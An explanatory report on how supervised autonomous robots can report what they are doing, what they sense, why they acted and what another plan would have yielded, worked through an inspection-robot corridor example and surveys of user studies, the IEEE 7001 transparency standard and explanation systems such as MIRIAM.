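# Four kinds of explanation for autonomous robot behaviour: why it acted, what it is doing, what it senses, and what would happen under another plan

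## The robot, its supervisor and the four questions

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal without a person steering each movement. Self-driving cars, camera drones and legged inspection robots are examples. Many work under a supervisor, a person who sets the task, watches over the robot and can intervene. Explainable robotics studies how such a robot can answer questions about its own behaviour. A supervisor's four main questions are what the robot is doing, what it senses, why it acted as it did, and what would happen if it followed another plan. Each question concerns a different part of the process that turns measurements into movement, so each answer draws on different data.

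MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Swiss company ANYbotics began delivering a four-legged autonomous robot that checks pumps, valves and pipes for leaks and overheating. In the example used here, a supervisor sends a similar robot to read a gauge. The west corridor takes 4 minutes if it is clear. If it is blocked, the robot must turn back and take the east corridor, for a total of 14 minutes. Going east from the start always takes 10 minutes. The robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle in the west corridor, and its software estimates the chance of a blockage at 0.7. The robot goes east. The obstacle is actually a cloud of steam that the robot could have walked through.

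### From sensor readings to movement

Roboticists traditionally describe the process as sense, plan, act. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar description, "See-Think-Act". The robot first processes raw signals into local observations, such as a solid surface some metres ahead. It combines these over time into an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it, and uses that estimate to choose a course of action. Other software turns the decision into a path the body can follow, and motor controllers constantly correct the robot's motion to keep it on that path. The movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the cycle starts again.

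The estimate is necessary because sensors show only part of the world. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, define a belief as the probability of each possible state of the world, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, the robot revises its belief *b* as follows:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

*s* is a possible earlier state and *s′* is a possible present one. T is the robot's model of how the world changes, and Z is its model of the sensor, which gives the probability of this reading if *s′* were the true state. The sign ∝ means that the robot then scales the results so they add up to 1.

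Nothing moves in the corridor, so T drops out of the calculation. Suppose the robot starts with a one-in-four chance that the west corridor is blocked, and its sensor model makes this scanner reading seven times as likely in a blocked corridor as in a clear one. The odds of a blockage rise from 1:3 to 7:3, which is a probability of 0.7. The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of seven is wrong because steam produces much the same reading whether or not there is anything solid behind it.

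*Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a tunnel test in which airborne dust looked like a wall in a real vehicle's laser data, and the vehicle kept trying to avoid an obstacle that stayed a constant distance ahead of it. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) explains that a laser beam passes through thin smoke, but software can mistake a thick cloud for an obstacle. The drones in *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), built for an underground search-and-rescue contest, could identify simulated fog, but their software still closed the foggy area to route planning because it could not filter out the fog reliably enough for them to fly through. An observer therefore cannot tell from a detour alone whether a robot has mistaken a cloud for a solid obstacle or correctly identified it as fog.

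A robot uses its beliefs and its goal to plan at several levels. Hu and colleagues give the example of putting a cup in a closed cabinet. Deciding to open the cabinet first is task planning, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating the grip is control. The inspection robot's choice between corridors is a task-level decision that depends on its belief. At a belief of 0.7, the west route takes an average of 11 minutes and the east route takes 10.

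Some robots would not keep the 0.7. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes systems that store a single assumed state of the world and plan again when an observation contradicts it. These systems are simpler to build, but their planners cannot weigh uncertain outcomes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that uncertainty can also be lost between components. When one component passes on a position estimate without its margin of error, the rest of the software is more likely to treat the estimate as certain. A robot that has stored only "west corridor: blocked" cannot later report how uncertain that was.

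The stages also run in parallel at different speeds. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while the three-dimensional map may update only twice. A decision can therefore rest on a map half a second old. To explain that decision afterwards, the robot needs the beliefs it held at the time, so it must keep an execution trace, a time-stamped record of readings, beliefs, goals, decisions and actions.

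Designers choose how much a robot records. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft transparency standard with graded requirements for the logs that accident investigators use. At level 2 the robot logs sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Reaching level 4 is harder because those reasons are inside the control software and can't be accessed through a robot's ordinary programming interface. Some newer robots use a single learned model to turn camera images into movement, which leaves fewer separate stages to log.

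### What a supervisor can see

A supervisor in a control room typically sees the robot's position on a map, its movement and perhaps a camera picture, but not its beliefs or the plans it rejected. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) presents MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators of underwater vehicles, who face this problem acutely. In one sample dialogue, the operator sees the vehicle spiralling upwards and asks why. The vehicle may be surfacing for a satellite position fix or moving to its safe depth. MIRIAM offers both explanations with medium confidence, and settles on the position fix only when the operator asks again later.

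Distance adds practical obstacles. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis on robots for underwater exploration and pipeline inspection, lists limited bandwidth, the lack of direct supervision and people's limited technical understanding of the robot. Supervisors may also be busy. In the experiment reported in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2021), participants had their own task to do while the robot acted. Someone in that position can easily miss the moment when the robot makes a decision, then look up to find the robot in an unexpected place.

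People fill such gaps using their mental model, which is their own understanding of how the robot works and what it will do. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues distinguish a functional understanding (what the robot does) from a structural one (how it works). Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) point out in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that when a robot explains nothing, people interpret its plan using their own understanding of the task. The supervisor in the example knows that the west corridor is shorter and has nothing solid in it. If the robot turns east, the supervisor might suspect a navigation fault or a locked door, and would respond differently to each.

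### Four kinds of answer

An *activity report* answers "what are you doing?" It gives the robot's current action, the goal of that action and the progress made. To produce the report, the robot needs its plan and a marker for the step it has reached.

A *sensing report* answers "what do you sense?" by giving sensor readings, or what the software has concluded from them, along with their uncertainty. In *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, Han and Norton (2019) expect only a minority of expert users to want raw sensor data, and think processed data is useful to both experts and non-experts.

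A *reason explanation* answers "why did you do that?" by giving the goals, beliefs, rules or causes that produced the action. Han and Norton also distinguish explaining why a robot performed its activities from summarising them.

An *alternative-plan explanation* answers "what would happen if you did this instead?" by giving the predicted result of another plan in the same situation. The robot has to compute that result from a model of what its actions lead to, because no log of past events contains it.

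Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why P?" generally mean "why P rather than Q?" In this contrastive question, Q is the foil, the thing the person expected. The foil reveals part of the asker's mental model, and it shortens the answer, which only has to cover the differences between P and Q. If software labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why not "magpie", the answer can leave out the beak and feathers, since magpies have them too. Similarly, "because the gauge is due for a reading" explains why the inspection robot set off rather than stayed put. It doesn't help a supervisor who expected the robot to take the west corridor, because the gauge is due whichever route the robot takes.

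The four kinds are a practical division, and other authors divide the questions differently. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use "what", "how" and "why", and subdivide "why". In their example, a robot sent for a cold fizzy drink heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" explains how this came about, while an answer about having a cold drink for later explains the purpose of the trip. Both count as reason explanations in this report. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, divide questions for household robots much more finely, into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

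### Two questions called "what if"

The questions "What if you had gone west?" and "What if the west corridor had been clear?" sound alike but require different computations. Here, *π(b, g)* denotes the plan that the robot's decision method, *π*, selects given belief *b* and goal *g*, and *R(p, b)* denotes the predicted result of following plan *p* under belief *b*.

To answer the question about going west, the robot changes the plan but keeps the world fixed. It computes *R(west, b)*, which is an outcome, such as a number of minutes. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) do this for automated planners in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They turn the user's foil into a constraint, have the planner solve the problem again with the same actions, goal and starting state, and compare the new plan with the original. The world held fixed is the robot's representation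 of it, so any false belief carries over into the prediction.

The question about a clear corridor changes the world, or the robot's belief about it, but not how the robot decides. To answer it, the robot computes *π(b′, g)* for a different belief *b′*, which gives an action. This kind of answer is a situation counterfactual. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a robot that ends a task because it rates its user's frustration at 0.8; at 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the exercise. Similarly, the inspection robot would have gone west if the chance of a blockage had been below 0.6. A situation counterfactual supports a reason explanation by showing which belief the choice depended on, but it doesn't show how the other choice would have turned out.

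The literature often groups questions about a different action with questions about a different situation. Marfil and colleagues put "What if I had acted differently?" and "what if the state were different?" on the same rung of a ladder of causal questions. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which deals with self-driving cars, a "what if" query normally changes what another vehicle does, but the category also includes "Why did you not turn right?", which changes the car's own actions. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe requires a "what would you do if … ?" function, and the example given is a care robot whose user might fall down. That is a situation counterfactual, so a robot that could only predict the results of alternative plans would not meet the requirement.

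### Faithful and plausible answers

An explanation is faithful when it names what produced the behaviour. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a paper on large language models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the reader finds the explanation. In robotics, Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may invent its answers. MIRIAM has a milder form of this problem. Its explanations come from a model built on an expert's commentary on mission videos, so they should make sense to operators, but they are faithful only to the extent that the expert interpreted the vehicle's behaviour correctly.

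*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that faithfulness is not always necessary. In its example, a service robot's behaviour has surprised someone, and a plausible enough answer that the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one. That may be enough for a passer-by, but a supervisor has to decide whether to intervene. If the robot answered "east is the usual inspection route", the supervisor would stop asking and the scanner's mistake would go undiscovered. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, which rules out such an answer.

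### Four answers about one corridor

A minute after the robot has entered the east corridor, the supervisor asks all four questions. Every answer in the table is faithful.

| Kind | Answer |
|---|---|
| Activity report | Walking through the east corridor to read the gauge. About 9 minutes left. |
| Sensing report | Laser scanner: obstacle halfway along the west corridor. Chance of a blockage: 0.7. |
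| Reason explanation | Chose the east corridor because the goal is to reach the gauge quickly and the west corridor is probably blocked. |
| Alternative-plan explanation | Going west from the start would have taken 11 minutes on average, against 10 by the east corridor. |

The supervisor knows that a valve is venting steam halfway along the west corridor. The activity report does not mention that corridor. The 11 minutes in the alternative-plan explanation will look long to someone who expected 4, but a locked door or a wet floor could account for it. The reason explanation is more useful because it includes the false belief, but it leaves out the evidence, and a supervisor may well assume that someone has left a pallet in the way and that the robot is better placed to know. Only the sensing report identifies the instrument and the spot, which is where the steam is. The supervisor can now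 turn the robot round, so that it takes 5 minutes (one back and 4 west) instead of the 9 still to go.

The correction depends on what the supervisor already knows. Someone who had not heard about the valve would conclude from the same sensing report that the corridor was blocked.

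## What people want to ask a robot

The supervisor in the corridor example asks one question of each kind. To find out what people ask when they choose their own questions, Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each person watched four or five of 15 videos and read two of 7 written reports.

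The videos averaged 35 seconds and came from public demonstrations by developers such as Google, Figure and Physical Intelligence. They showed robots folding laundry, filling a dishwasher or feeding a cat. The written reports listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, for example cleaning the dishes, tidying the living room and washing the windows.

Participants were then instructed to write down questions they would want to ask to make the robot explain itself. In a second prompt, they could go beyond the scene and suggest what else such a robot should be able to answer about its task and behaviour. They rated the importance of each of their questions from 1 to 5.

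One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories drawn from the questions themselves. A second person re-sorted 96 of the questions and agreed with the first on 79% of them. The category counts add up to 1,948, so some questions apparently fall into two categories.

### How the questions map onto the four kinds

The table arranges the 12 categories by the kind of answer they call for. Some categories fit only loosely, such as "time", which covers both how long a task took and how often the robot does it.

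| Answer needed | Categories and their shares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity report | Execution details 21.4%, time 6.5%, future actions 4.3% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" |
| Sensing report | State of the environment 8.1%, how the robot knew something 6.4% | "Did the dishes look rinsed when you put them in the dishwasher?" |
| Reason explanation | Why 9.8%, how the robot decided 5.4% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
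| Alternative-plan explanation | No category | |
| Behaviour in another situation | Potential issues 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| None of these | Abilities 12.6%, the robot's assessment of its work 10.7%, mental state 6.2%, technical details 2.7% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |

Roughly a third of the questions concern the robot's activity, twice as many as ask for reasons. Many of these are about work the robot has already finished, and half of all the questions in the dataset are in the past tense. To answer questions about the past, the robot needs an execution trace that includes the objects it handled. It also needs a record of its surroundings. Unless it recorded the state of the dishes as it loaded them, it cannot answer the question about rinsing without guessing.

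People name a foil, the alternative they expected, in 28% of the why-questions, as when someone asks why the robot threw the milk away instead of checking first. For the rest, the robot has to work out what the person expected. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that if someone asks why it chose an orange, the robot could look at which other fruits were on the table.

Few people, if any, seem to have asked how a different plan would have turned out. The dataset has a "what-if" subcategory of 77 questions, but its definition covers difficulties, errors and changes in external circumstances, so these questions are about what the robot would do in another situation. The scenarios may explain the gap. A video of a robot folding a T-shirt shows no other method to compare, whereas a supervisor who expected a 4-minute walk and sees a 10-minute one has an obvious alternative to ask about.

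The remaining third of the questions fall outside all four kinds, though some would matter a great deal to a supervisor. Someone who sets a robot's tasks needs to know what it can do, and the robot can answer only if it has a list of its abilities or a model that predicts them. To say how well a task went, it needs a record of its usual performance to compare against. The 120 mental-state questions are more mixed. They include 58 that test the robot's understanding, such as which tasks it thinks belong to cleaning a room, and 38 about its emotions. Wachowiak and colleagues have since used the categories to benchmark a question-answering system.

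### Who is asking, and what they have already seen

People who had read a written report asked about execution details more often than people who had watched a video (36% of questions versus 16%). Videos led to more questions about abilities and mental state. Wachowiak and colleagues attribute the difference to what each format leaves out. A reader can't tell from "I cleaned the dishes" which dishes were cleaned, how, or where they went, but a video shows all of that.

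They compare the reader of a written report to a supervising user who returns after the robot has finished. The inspection robot's supervisor would be in that position if they opened a log at the end of a shift and found only "gauge read, east corridor, 10 minutes". A supervisor following the robot live on a map is somewhere in between, able to see the turn east but not the obstacle. The questions a robot should be ready to answer therefore depend partly on what its interface already shows.

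Some of the difference may also come from failures, such as a broken plate, described in a few of the written reports. The researchers plan to add videos of robot errors only in future work. Questions about the details of a failure count as execution details, so the described failures would have raised that category's share among readers.

What people asked also varied with their experience with robots. The 76 participants who rated their experience at 3 or below on a 7-point scale devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the environment, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 who rated it higher. The more experienced group devoted a larger share of its questions to potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot made its decisions (by 3.5).

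There is only weak evidence that a professional supervisor would resemble the second group. The group is small, its members judged their own experience, and only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. Experience with robots is also different from knowing a particular site, so an expert who has been away from the plant for a week still has to ask whether the west corridor is clear.

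### What the importance ratings measure

Questions about potential issues had the highest average importance, at 4.01 out of 5, and questions about how the robot knew something averaged about 3.95. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest of the 12 categories, just above mental state at 3.53. These averages are adjusted for some participants giving higher ratings overall and some scenarios prompting more important questions. The gap of 0.43 between potential issues and why-questions is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007), though it is smaller than the typical variation between participants (0.58).

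Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that designers could use these results to decide which kinds of question to prioritise. A developer might, for example, build answers to "what if" questions before answers to "why" questions. That would be a mistake for a supervised robot because of where the ratings come from.

Participants rated only the questions they had written themselves. The 4.01 rating came from people who had already thought of something that might go wrong, so they naturally considered it important. Someone looking for another question to write might ask why the robot flipped the waffle at the end and rate that question 3. Because participants did not rate a common list, the data do not show whether a person would rather have a reason or a hypothetical for the same event.

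The scenarios also showed people little that needed explaining. Demonstration videos mostly show robots succeeding, and only 26 of the 190 why-questions were about a failure or something the robot could not do. The participants had no task at stake and saw each robot perform each task only once. They also had no way to intervene, whereas a supervisor values an answer partly for whether it changes the decision to step in.

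The finding that people have many questions besides "why" is better supported. The instructions called for questions that would make the robot explain itself, which should have favoured why-questions, but these made up less than a tenth of the total.

### When something looks wrong

The same group had earlier shown 186 participants 16 videos of robots and asked how the robot should communicate afterwards (*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024). Four of the videos show successes, and the other twelve show two each of errors, inability, uncertainty, suboptimal behaviour, unforeseen circumstances and breaches of social norms (*HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024).

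In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024), participants rated six robot responses from 1 to 5: apologise, explain why it did that, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except normal, successful behaviour. The other responses were useful in a much narrower range of situations.

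This largely explains the low rating of why-questions in the later dataset, where most of the robots were working normally. The inspection robot's detour would count as a problem in both the supervisor's view and the robot's. Going east looks like a suboptimal path to a supervisor who knows the west corridor is shorter, but given the robot's beliefs it is a response to unforeseen circumstances. The 2024 study included a video of each type of situation, and people wanted a reason in both.

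However, the study can't be used to rank the four kinds of answer, because none of its six options was a report of what the robot had sensed or a prediction of how another plan would have gone. "Say what is happening" is close to an activity report. The participants were also watching other people's robots. Their general attitude to robots had no significant effect on which responses they preferred, but in the later dataset, people with more positive attitudes rated their questions as somewhat more important.

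*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) reports a similar result for a robot that helps clean a kitchen. Users wanted explanations in surprising situations, and preferred short ones that clearly stated the intention behind the confusing action. A robot that speaks without being asked needs a rule for when to do so, since badly timed explanations annoy people.

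### The explanations people expect

People also expect answers to take a certain form, and a robot's appearance slightly affects what they expect. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and told them it did household chores. One was Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a gripper arm and scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness. The others were Nao, a humanoid that scores 46, and Nadine, which looks very much like a woman and scores 97. For each of ten actions, participants wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot, which produced 1,800 explanations.

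Kopecka and Such then counted how many referred to mental capacities such as thinking, wanting or perceiving. These made up 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The association with appearance is weak (a rank correlation of 0.18), and because the study was exploratory, the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Explanations in technical language, such as a sensor being triggered, were more common for the Toyota robot.

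"The fridge was empty" counted as a reference to perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, although neither mentions a mental state. Both are ordinary reason explanations, the first giving a belief and the second a goal. The high percentages therefore do not mean that most people think a robot has a mind. Only four explanations mentioned feelings, and only two named an alternative the robot had decided against.

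An explanation like "The fridge was empty" is a problem for a supervisor because it states the robot's belief as fact. The inspection robot's equivalent would be "The west corridor was blocked", which is false. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. Their participants saw only a still picture and a one-line description of each action, and had no reason to doubt that the fridge was empty.

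### The order of levels in IEEE 7001

Designers who want a transparency target can use IEEE 7001-2021, the standard whose draft Winfield and colleagues describe. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) dates its publication to 4 March 2022. The standard has separate scales for five groups, including accident investigators and end users. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the published levels for end users, which differ in places from the draft.

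| Level | 2021 draft, for robots | Published standard, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | General information on how the system works |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
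| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The word "just" in level 3 of the draft means the function only has to explain the robot's previous action, in displayed or spoken text. The corridor supervisor asks a minute after the robot has turned east. By then the previous action might be stepping over a pipe, so the explanation might not cover the turn. The published version, as Winikoff and colleagues summarise it, doesn't have this limit. Level 4 calls for a situation counterfactual.

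According to Winfield and colleagues, the working group started with measures that well-designed robots already had and made each level harder than the one before, with levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in 2021. The order puts "what if" above "why", as the importance ratings do, but only by coincidence, because it was not based on what users most want to know. The draft levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer could provide level 4 without level 3.

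The scale has a large gap when compared with the questions people asked. A manual could answer many questions about abilities and technical details, and some about potential issues, such as what happens when the robot drops a piece of clothing, but not whether the robot switched off the washing machine this morning. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, but only the "why" has its own level. Continuous explanation at level 5 might include the robot's current activity and what it senses, though the summary mentions neither.

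In Winfield and colleagues' worked example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, the requirements for the general public include lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing. The robot's users get a manual and an interactive guide. The example leaves out levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours.

Winikoff and colleagues think the standard covers explanation too briefly and propose a more detailed scoresheet. Some boxes record whether a system can answer factual questions about what it did and will do, as well as "why", "why not" and contrastive questions. Others record whether its explanations draw on beliefs and percepts, and whether they include a level of confidence, such as the inspection robot's 0.7. The "what-if" box, like level 4 of the standard, is for questions about what the robot would do in a different situation, so an assessor could tick every type of question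 listed for a robot that could not work out how long the west corridor would have taken.

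## Explaining what the robot is doing

One minute after entering the east corridor, the inspection robot gave an activity report with its action, goal and progress: "Walking through the east corridor to read the gauge. About 9 minutes left."

Telemetry, the stream of measurements a robot sends to its control room, includes its position, speed and battery level. It does not include the robot's goal, so the supervisor has to work out what the robot is trying to do.

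A reason explanation would add why the robot is in this corridor and not the other. The two kinds of explanation can be hard to tell apart, because "to read the gauge" states a purpose, and a purpose is sometimes all that a person asking "why?" wants. But the phrase would be just as true of a robot in the west corridor, so it doesn't explain the choice of route.

"The next step is to read the gauge" describes the robot's plan, and remains true even if a locked door later stops the robot. "About 9 minutes left" forecasts what will happen, since it depends on how fast the robot can walk the rest of the way. This estimate belongs in the activity report only as a measure of progress, and a robot that can't estimate its speed reliably could give the distance covered instead.

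### One moment, several true descriptions

During that minute the robot is moving its legs, walking east and going to read the gauge. All three descriptions are true, and a goal hierarchy links them:

- Goal: read the gauge
  - Subgoal: reach the gauge
    - Step: walk through the east corridor
      - Action: move the front left leg

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, label the branches of a behaviour tree as goals, subgoals, steps and actions. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of tasks that control software runs through to select the next action. With these labels, the software can start from whatever task is running and follow the links upwards to find the task's purpose, or downwards to find how the robot is carrying it out.

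The software also needs a rule for how much detail to give. In *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, Han, Allspaw and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the listener's expertise. When a robot arm fails to pick something up, an expert operator would hear that the software found no valid inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that puts the hand in the right place, while a bystander would hear "I could not reach the object."

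A useful description has to suit people's expertise and also tell them something they don't know. The corridor supervisor can see a dot moving east on the map, so "walking east" adds nothing. They set the task themselves, so "going to read the gauge" only confirms that the robot is still working on it. They need a description between these two levels, such as "taking the east corridor to the gauge". A technician who meets the robot in that corridor needs to know its goal instead.

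Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, turn this idea into a calculation. The robot keeps an estimate of which plans the listener thinks it might be following, and picks the message that most increases the probability of the true one. For a plan *p* and a message *m*, the gain in bits is:

gain(m) = log₂ P(p | m) − log₂ P(p)

Suppose the technician thinks the robot is equally likely to be reading the gauge, checking a pump or returning to its charger, and all three routes use the east corridor. If the robot says "I will walk through the east corridor", the technician still gives the true plan a probability of one third, so the gain is zero. If it says "I will read the gauge", that probability rises to 1, and the gain is about 1.6 bits.

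Persiani and Hellström tested the method with 10 people, who imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking for its plan. In each of 12 on-screen scenarios, participants read a plan, averaging about nine actions, one action at a time and guessed which of three goals the robot had. When the most informative actions came first, participants guessed correctly 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when it was listed backwards from the last action, and almost all of it when it was listed in the order of execution. The advantage over execution order is clear despite the small sample (p = 0.0014), but it applies to people who don't know the goal. Supervisors usually know it, so the robot's model of the listener has to include the tasks those supervisors have set.

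### From execution trace to sentence

The inspection robot's execution trace might contain these entries when the supervisor asks what it is doing:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Task received: read the gauge |
| 10:00:01 | Laser scanner: obstacle halfway along the west corridor |
| 10:00:01 | Belief: west corridor blocked, probability 0.7 |
| 10:00:02 | Plan chosen: east corridor, then gauge; expected time 10 minutes |
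| 10:00:03 | Action started: walk through the east corridor |
| 10:00:03 to 10:01:03 | Position and joint angles, many times a second |

The software first selects the events relevant to the question. An activity report needs the task, the plan, the action and the latest position, but not the scanner reading or the belief. It then groups the events, placing thousands of position entries under one walking action and that action under the task. Next it sets the level of detail, for example by replacing coordinates with "the east corridor". Finally it puts the result into words, often using a template such as "[action] to [goal]. About [time] left."

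*Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) uses "verbalization" to mean turning a robot's experience into language. It provides three settings for adjusting the level of detail, for a robot that accompanies visitors and carries objects around Carnegie Mellon University.

| Setting | What it controls | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; named rooms and corridors |
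| Specificity | Amount of detail | One statement for the whole route; one per floor; one per stretch of the route |
| Locality | Part of the route | All of it; one building or floor; the area around one place |

The algorithm chooses a vocabulary, labels the route with landmarks from the map, selects the part the listener wants and divides it into segments. It then fills in a template for each segment and joins the sentences. For one trip between offices on different floors, the detailed version with named places has seven clauses, with references to the elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. With other settings, the algorithm describes the same trip as "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

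Rosenthal and colleagues generated narratives for 24 routes using all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the most general ones averaged 10 to 18. The researchers did not test whether readers understood the narratives.

The algorithm can also narrate planned routes, but it does not distinguish them from routes the robot has already taken. That is risky for a supervised robot. If the inspection robot had planned to go west but met an obstacle and turned back, a narrative generated from the original plan would describe a walk that never happened. Reports about past actions therefore have to be generated from the trace of what the robot did.

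*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended verbalization to a humanoid's kitchen work. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) made it work for task plans in general. An expert tags each type of action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "from the …" and "to the …", and the software builds sentences from the tags in the past, present or future tense.

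PlanVerb shortens a plan by merging consecutive actions. Moves from A to B, B to C and C to D become one move from A to D, and picking up three objects in turn becomes a single action with three objects. Less abstract settings keep the intermediate points as "via …", but the most abstract one omits them. It would reduce a 14-minute trip up the west corridor, back, and along the east corridor to "walked to the gauge", which is true but omits the detour, the part a supervisor would most want to know about.

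Canal and colleagues also added a fourth setting, which controls how much detail the text gives about the links between actions. With this setting, a robot called Tomo can report that going to the office entrance will let it pick up the post, so that it can later leave the post at the main desk. These links show what each action makes possible, but not why the planner chose this plan over another.

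In a survey, 42 people read two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots. One was a step-by-step list, and the other was shorter and included the links. After reading the linked version, more than 80% could correctly say why particular actions were in the plan, compared with about half after reading the list. This is unsurprising, since only the shorter version stated the links that the questions were about. The survey did not test which version gave people a better idea of what the robots would do.

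Language models can now replace the templates, as in the narration system in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), but the earlier steps still determine which facts are available to describe.

### MIRIAM

MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, answers questions about what a vehicle is doing and why. Operators can ask about its plan, objectives, past activities and progress (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, *MIRIAM*, 2017). The interface also alerts them to important events, such as faults, without being asked. It runs next to a map display, and *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence that the combination helps operators keep track of what is happening.

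The software uses hand-written rules to interpret each question and takes vehicle names from the mission plan. It can handle follow-up questions. After asking where a vehicle is, an operator can ask "What is its estimated time to completion?" After asking about one vehicle's battery, the operator can type "What about vehicle1?"

To answer a "why" question, MIRIAM compares the mission's status and history with a decision tree built from an expert's commentary. It labels each possible explanation as high confidence (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The wording comes from templates because customers in the military and energy sectors prefer fixed phrases. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also report informal feedback suggesting that words such as "likely" could make operators trust the reports less.

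Some of the "why" answers are activity reports by the definition used here. In the example of the spiralling vehicle, "getting a satellite position fix" names the action the movement is part of. MIRIAM may offer several possible actions because it has to infer the action from outside the vehicle's control software. The inspection robot has its current action on record, so it needs to give only one.

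Underwater communication is slow and unreliable, so an answer that was correct when the vehicle sent it may be out of date. An operator needs to know when the vehicle last made contact in order to judge whether "surveying area 2" describes what it is doing now or what it was doing ten minutes ago.

### How much detail operators want

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested how MIRIAM should word its explanations. They varied *soundness*, which here means how detailed each explanation is, and *completeness*, which means whether MIRIAM lists every possible explanation or only the most probable. A brief explanation would be that the vehicle is getting a position fix. The detailed version adds that it is doing so at the start of a survey to improve the data.

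The 21 participants worked with software for underwater vehicles as operators, developers or engineers. Each watched three mission videos alongside a chat in one of three styles, with seven people per style. They watched an operator ask the questions and did not supervise a vehicle themselves. After each video they rated statements from 1 to 7, and at the end they completed a trust questionnaire.

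| Average rating | Brief, all candidates | Detailed, all candidates | Detailed, one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the vehicles were doing | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| Worth reading | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust (out of 100) | 72.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 |

The brief style scored significantly higher than both other styles on the two questions about understanding. The styles did not differ significantly in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading. One video may help to explain the low scores for giving a single candidate. In it, the most probable explanation changed between the operator's two questions, so MIRIAM's second answer seemed to contradict its first.

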